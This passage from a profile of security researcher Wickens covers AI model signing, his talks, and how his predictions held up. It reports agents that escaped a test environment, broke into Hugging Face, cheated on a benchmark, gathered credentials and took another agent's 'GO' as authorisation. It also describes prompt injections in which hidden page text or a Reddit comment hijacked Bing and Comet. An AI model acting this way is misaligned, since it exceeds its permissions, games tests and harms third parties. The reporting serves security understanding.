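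The other measure is to sign datasets and other associated files as well as the model. In a 15-minute talk scheduled for 26 June 2025 at an OpenSSF conference in Denver, Maruseac and Wickens (2025) proposed extending the manifest to include them. Combined with records of how each model was made, this would let a company identify the datasets that went into a model, or find every model trained on a poisoned dataset before using any of them. Like the specification, the talk is joint work, and the abstract doesn't distinguish Wickens's ideas from Maruseac's. Maruseac (2025) was due to present much the same material alone two weeks later, in *From Model to Trust*, at a scientific computing conference.

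CoSAI's paper describes these provenance records as signed claims. A maker might state that it produced a model by a certain process from certain inputs, or that the model reached a certain score on a test. Such claims wouldn't reveal a hidden backdoor, but if somebody found one, the claims would help show where it came from and which other models inherited it. A signer can also lie, and CoSAI's answer is that users who discover a false claim can stop trusting the signer.

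Most of this was still a plan in July 2026. The existing format allowed only one statement per file, so a model with a long history could need dozens of extra files. The group wanted to put all the statements into a single file before releasing version 2, but it had not settled on a format. One proposal was to give each statement its own line, but then somebody could delete a line. Signing should be easier to extend, because the software treats a model as a folder of files and can handle a dataset, or the instruction files that AI agents use, in almost the same way.

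### Who signs and who checks

NVIDIA was the first large adopter. It has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, the month before version 1.0, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Signed models carry a badge, and users can check the signatures themselves with a certificate downloaded from NVIDIA's catalogue service. An attacker who controlled that service might be able to replace the model, the signature and the certificate together, though someone who had saved an earlier copy of the certificate would notice.

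Google tested signing on Kaggle, its site for sharing datasets and models. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which authors upload models as usual, and the site signs them in the background under the author's account and displays the result. A year later, Maruseac spoke of signing and checking on Kaggle as working features, though he did not say whether they covered every model there. Users still have to trust Kaggle, because it vouches for the accounts.

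Two model makers have also adopted the practice. In October 2025, Cohere's *Securing AI supply chains* announced that the company had signed all its Command models on Hugging Face. IBM signs Granite models with the project's software, but IBM's *Signature verification* still calls the feature experimental. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces a tool that checks model signatures in Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing software on many machines.

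Checking signatures is further behind than signing. Maruseac named NVIDIA's catalogue and Kaggle as the hubs that had adopted the project's work, but not Hugging Face, where Cohere's users have to run the check themselves. He also wanted the check built into tools such as Ollama, which downloads models in the background when a user first runs them. Neither NVIDIA nor OpenSSF has said how many people check the signatures on the models they download. The most effective change would probably be for libraries such as PyTorch to refuse any model that fails the check, since this would protect users without them having to do anything. Google was working towards that in October 2023, and in July 2026 Maruseac still described it as something that might happen.

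## What has he said about AI risk, and how has it held up?

Wickens has given talks and interviews on AI security since at least 2023. For most of the talks, the organisers' pages give little more than a title and a short description. The best source for his opinions is the mnemonic podcast episode *Models Always Lie*, which has a full transcript. Metacast's *Securing AI Models* (2023) dates his first appearance on the show to 25 September 2023, and *Models Always Lie* followed seven months later, in about April 2024. Enough has happened since then to check several of his claims.

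### Talks

The dates of his early talks are the hardest to establish. He surveyed recent attacks on AI systems at LABScon, a conference for security researchers, but the conference's page for the talk, *Rage against the machine (learning)*, gives no year. His BSides Las Vegas biography from August 2024 lists LABScon, which suggests he spoke there before then. However, the LABScon page calls him a research director, and he was still a senior researcher in late September 2023. The organisers may have updated his biography after the talk.

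The August 2024 biography also lists BSides San Francisco, the AI Village at the hacker conference DEF CON, and 44CON in London, without years. A 2023 talk with Janus at BSides San Francisco would be consistent with that list, but his biographies don't confirm the year, subject or co-speaker. A 2024 talk at CanSecWest is even less certain, because none of his biographies mentions that conference.

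The record is clearer from August 2024. On 6 August, he and Travis Smith taught a class in Las Vegas that showed beginners how to exploit models and get around their predictions. At LABScon that year he ran a workshop, *The AI-talian Job*, in which participants attacked the AI systems of an invented bank. They got confidential data out of a language model connected to the bank's records, then used it to forge cheques. According to SANS, he also gave the opening keynote at SCORED 2024, a workshop on software supply-chain security, but SANS does not give the keynote's subject.

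In 2025 he was on the programme at BSidesSF, in addition to the Denver talk with Maruseac on signing and the regulation forum in Brussels. He also discussed HiddenLayer's annual threat report on the Cybersecurity Defenders Podcast, in the episode *The AI Threat Landscape Report*.

### Old flaws in new tools

In the April 2024 interview, Wickens said the software used to build and run AI models had the kinds of flaws seen in ordinary software about 20 years earlier. Breaking into an iPhone now takes a long chain of exploits, but AI tools still had basic faults such as path traversal, where an attacker tricks a program into opening files outside the folder it is meant to use. Some services didn't ask users to log in, and some were designed to run any code sent to them.

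He gave two main reasons. First, companies had adopted AI in a hurry, and much of the tooling came from people at universities who had never worked under the software industry's secure-development routines. Second, security researchers had paid these tools little attention. He didn't blame the data scientists, and said security specialists should help them catch up.

Wickens offered no figures for the 20-year comparison, which is the impression of someone whose job is to look for such faults. Later events have supported its substance. In July 2026, intruders got into Hugging Face with a malicious dataset that made one of its machines run code, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). CERT/CC was still warning about code in model repositories that September.

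Wickens also argued that companies should see data scientists as highly privileged users, like the administrators who can log in to every machine. Data scientists often have access to large amounts of sensitive data and to the systems that build models for customers, so somebody who takes over one account could steal the data or tamper with the models. The fake OpenAI release of May 2026 is a reason to take this seriously, since its malware stole passwords from the computers of people trying out a model.

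### Agents and hostile web pages

An AI agent is a system that acts for its user, for example by browsing the web or sending email. When the podcast's host, Robby Peralta, asked about agents, Wickens said the risk grows with each system an agent can reach. His main worry was prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in text or images that a language model reads, so that the model follows them instead of its user's instructions.

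An attacker can plant instructions in content the model reads, without talking to the model directly. Wickens credited the researcher Kai Greshake with showing that a web page could carry these instructions in text too small or too pale for people to see. Microsoft's Bing assistant read such a page and began suggesting spam links and talking like a pirate. Wickens had also heard a speaker at Black Hat Europe, a security conference, suggest that a doctored image on Wikipedia could do the same to every model that processed it.

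Wickens gave the example of an agent that can browse the web, read a company's customer records and send email. It reads a hostile page, copies the records to a public service and emails them out. He admitted that many things would have to go right for the attacker, but thought such an attack was coming.

Something very close to it happened 16 months later. Comet is a web browser from the AI company Perplexity, with an assistant that can act on the user's behalf. In August 2025, Chaikin and Sahib described a flaw in Comet, found by Artem Chaikin, in *Agentic Browser Security*. Both work for Brave, which makes a competing browser and was building a similar assistant. When a user asked for a summary of a page, Comet passed part of the page to its language model without separating the user's instructions from the page's text. Willison (2025) quotes the key passage on this in a blog note, also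 titled *Agentic Browser Security*.

In the demonstration, the hostile text was a comment on the discussion site Reddit. Beebom's *Perplexity’s Comet AI Browser Can Be Hijacked Through Malicious Instructions* reports that the assistant read the comment, fetched a one-time login code from the user's Gmail account and posted it in a reply that the attacker could read. This is the attack Wickens had described, except for the kind of data stolen, and it needed only a plain text comment. However, it was a test by researchers, and there is no known victim.

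Criminal use has been slower to appear. Google searched billions of public web pages for such instructions and found mostly pranks and experiments, although malicious ones increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, as quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*. The search excluded social media, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, so it may well have missed attacks like the one on Comet.

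Wickens called the contest between prompt injection and its defences a cat-and-mouse game, because there are as many ways to write an injection as to write a sentence. Attempts to fix Comet followed a similar pattern. Brave reported the flaw on 25 July 2025, and Perplexity's first fix, two days later, was incomplete. A patch seemed to work on 13 August, but Brave later found that it didn't fully solve the problem, according to the ToolsLib blog. In June 2026, the security firm LayerX got several AI browsers, including Comet, to leak login details (Mascellino, 2026, *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*). The following month, Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four research teams that had each broken AI agents in a different way within ten days.

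He made the remark while explaining a new HiddenLayer product that checks what goes into a language model and what comes out, so he had a commercial reason to say that a model's own safeguards were not enough. The later cases support him, but they also count against filters, since an attacker can reword an injection until it gets past one. Earlier in the interview he had said that agents should be "ironclad" against prompt injection, which is hard to reconcile with a game that never ends. His point about access is more useful, because an agent that can't open the user's mailbox can't leak a login code from it, however cleverly somebody words the web page.

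### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents caused serious harm without any hostile page. OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards on several of its models to test how well the models could exploit software flaws, using a benchmark called ExploitGym. The agents got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, looking for the benchmark's answers.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible. The intruders had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no evidence that they had tampered with the public models on its site. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged on 21 July that its models were behind the attack and described them as "hyperfocused" on solving the benchmark.

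A fuller account, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), followed on 26 August. It attributes most of the activity to a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that looked impossible. They shared discoveries on a message board they had improvised, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among those 198.

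Most of the agents had already cheated to get the answers they needed. They had read the benchmark's paper and expected the grading program to check how they had found each answer. OpenAI's version didn't check, so the break-in didn't improve their scores.

In Wickens's 2024 scenario, an outside attacker turns an agent against its user. In July 2026, no outsider had given the agents hostile instructions, and they targeted Hugging Face because it might help with a task OpenAI had set. Wickens's rule about access doesn't cover the case well either. It works for an agent that stays within its permissions, but these agents found ways to give themselves more.

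One episode does resemble prompt injection. An agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because the company was not part of its task. Another agent posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on. It followed an instruction from a source it had no reason to trust, much as Comet did with the Reddit comment. Other agents read the board and refused to take part.

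The incident is weaker evidence about the agents people ordinarily use. OpenAI later found that its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same kind of test when they ran with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. The company still called the incident a "warning shot".

HiddenLayer's *Dead Drops in Public*, published on 31 July 2026, examines 510 files that the agents had left in two public repositories over less than nine hours. The files included tools for a much broader intrusion than a search for test answers would need, and HiddenLayer could not tell why. OpenAI's August account offers a likely explanation: some agents had stopped working on their own tasks and were collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group.

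The analysis also bears on Wickens's earlier work at BlackBerry, where his team looked for clues about attackers in how they set up their tools. HiddenLayer found that the agents had produced careful encryption and crude eight-line scripts on the same day, and concluded that a tool's quality now reveals little about its maker. The article credits the company's research team without naming anyone. Wickens runs threat intelligence there, so he may have worked on it, but the analysis can't be attributed to him.

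### AI as a first-pass analyst

Wickens was more optimistic about AI as a tool for defenders. A security team's software produces more alerts than its staff can read, so he wanted language models to sort them first and people to review the results. He didn't want companies to hand the whole job over to the models. He admitted he was a little out of touch with day-to-day security operations because he had moved into AI research.

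Hugging Face's response in July 2026 to an intrusion is a good test of the idea, because the company was already working this way. A language model sorted its security alerts and picked out the pattern that led the company to the intrusion. Staff then used AI agents to go through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days.

The people were probably the slower part, and human review only helps if the reviewer sees the warning in time and passes it on. The intruders spread through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, and one of the company's fixes was to ensure that a serious alert reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week. OpenAI had a similar problem. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission, but the managers who handled a related security incident in July did not know how significant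 this was.

Hugging Face also ran into a difficulty that Wickens hadn't mentioned. It first tried commercial models for the investigation, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the evidence was full of real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model it could run on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the evidence from leaving the company, which fits the main advice Wickens gave in 2024 about outside AI services, which was to know where your data is going and what the provider may do with it.

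### HiddenLayer's surveys

In the interview, Wickens also presented HiddenLayer's 2024 threat report, which drew on a survey of about 150 IT leaders. He said that large companies used about 1,700 models on average, and that 98% of respondents considered AI at least somewhat crucial to their business. About 77% said they had identified a breach related to their AI.

Peralta doubted the last figure and asked whether these companies were HiddenLayer's customers, since it was hard to see how so many others could have detected such a thing. Wickens did not say. He suggested that companies might notice somebody trying to subvert a model or get at its data, but said he wasn't sure how much they could see.

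The 77% figure is in doubt. If respondents decide for themselves what counts as a breach, a survey can include both attempts to fool a model and thefts of customer records, which are much more serious. The figure is better evidence that IT leaders were worried about AI security than of how often anyone broke into an AI system.

The 2026 report is based on a survey of 250 IT and security leaders, according to the press release from HiddenLayer (2026) on 18 March. HiddenLayer's *AI Threat Landscape 2026* (2026), the web page that promotes the report, instead refers to "500+ security professionals" and doesn't explain the difference. The press release gives these main results:

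| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Use open repositories | 93% |
| Consider shadow AI a definite or probable problem | 76% |
| Have withheld reports of a breach for fear of the reaction | 53% |
| Name malware in public model and code repositories as a source of AI-related breaches | 35% |
| Don't know whether they had an AI breach in the past 12 months | 31% |

Shadow AI means AI tools that employees use without their company's approval. The share who saw it as a problem had risen from 61% the year before.

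The 31% is a partial answer to Peralta's question, because it suggests that many companies can't tell whether anyone has attacked their AI. The 35% fits Wickens's work on model files, but it includes malware in ordinary code, so it doesn't show how common attacks through models are. The headline finding was that agents were linked to one in eight reported AI breaches. The release doesn't give the number of breaches behind that figure, and with 250 respondents it could be small.

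HiddenLayer sells the defences that the report recommends. The 2026 edition tells companies to monitor their AI systems while they run and to test them with simulated attacks, and the company has a product for each. It also calls it a weakness that only 34% of organisations use an outside partner to detect AI threats, a service HiddenLayer provides. In September 2026 the company raised $100 million, largely to expand its runtime security products (Arghire, 2026, *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security*). The advice may still be good, and the July intrusion is a reason to monitor agents closely, but a survey by a company that doesn't sell these products would be stronger support for it.

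Wickens's part in these reports is hard to measure. He presented the 2024 survey as his team's work and went on a podcast to discuss the 2025 edition. The 2026 press release quotes Sestito and Janus but does not mention him.

### Alignment and loss of control

Wickens has no known public position on whether people could lose control of advanced AI, or on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. His published work and the April 2024 interview are about security, where the danger usually comes from a person who attacks or misuses a system.

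The closest he came to discussing loss of control in the interview was saying that handing more decisions to "an unknown entity" adds risk. He was talking about agents, and went straight on to how an attacker could exploit them. He also worried that models would learn from other models' mistakes until people could no longer find correct answers to their questions, which is a concern more about reliable information than control. He wondered aloud whether this was doom-saying.

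Informa Connect listed him for a session at the Brussels forum in September 2025 on how governments regulate AI and how they should, but there is no public record of what he said. The mnemonic podcast's profile of him presents his research as a way past "abstract discussions of AI risk" because it shows how attackers manipulate real systems.
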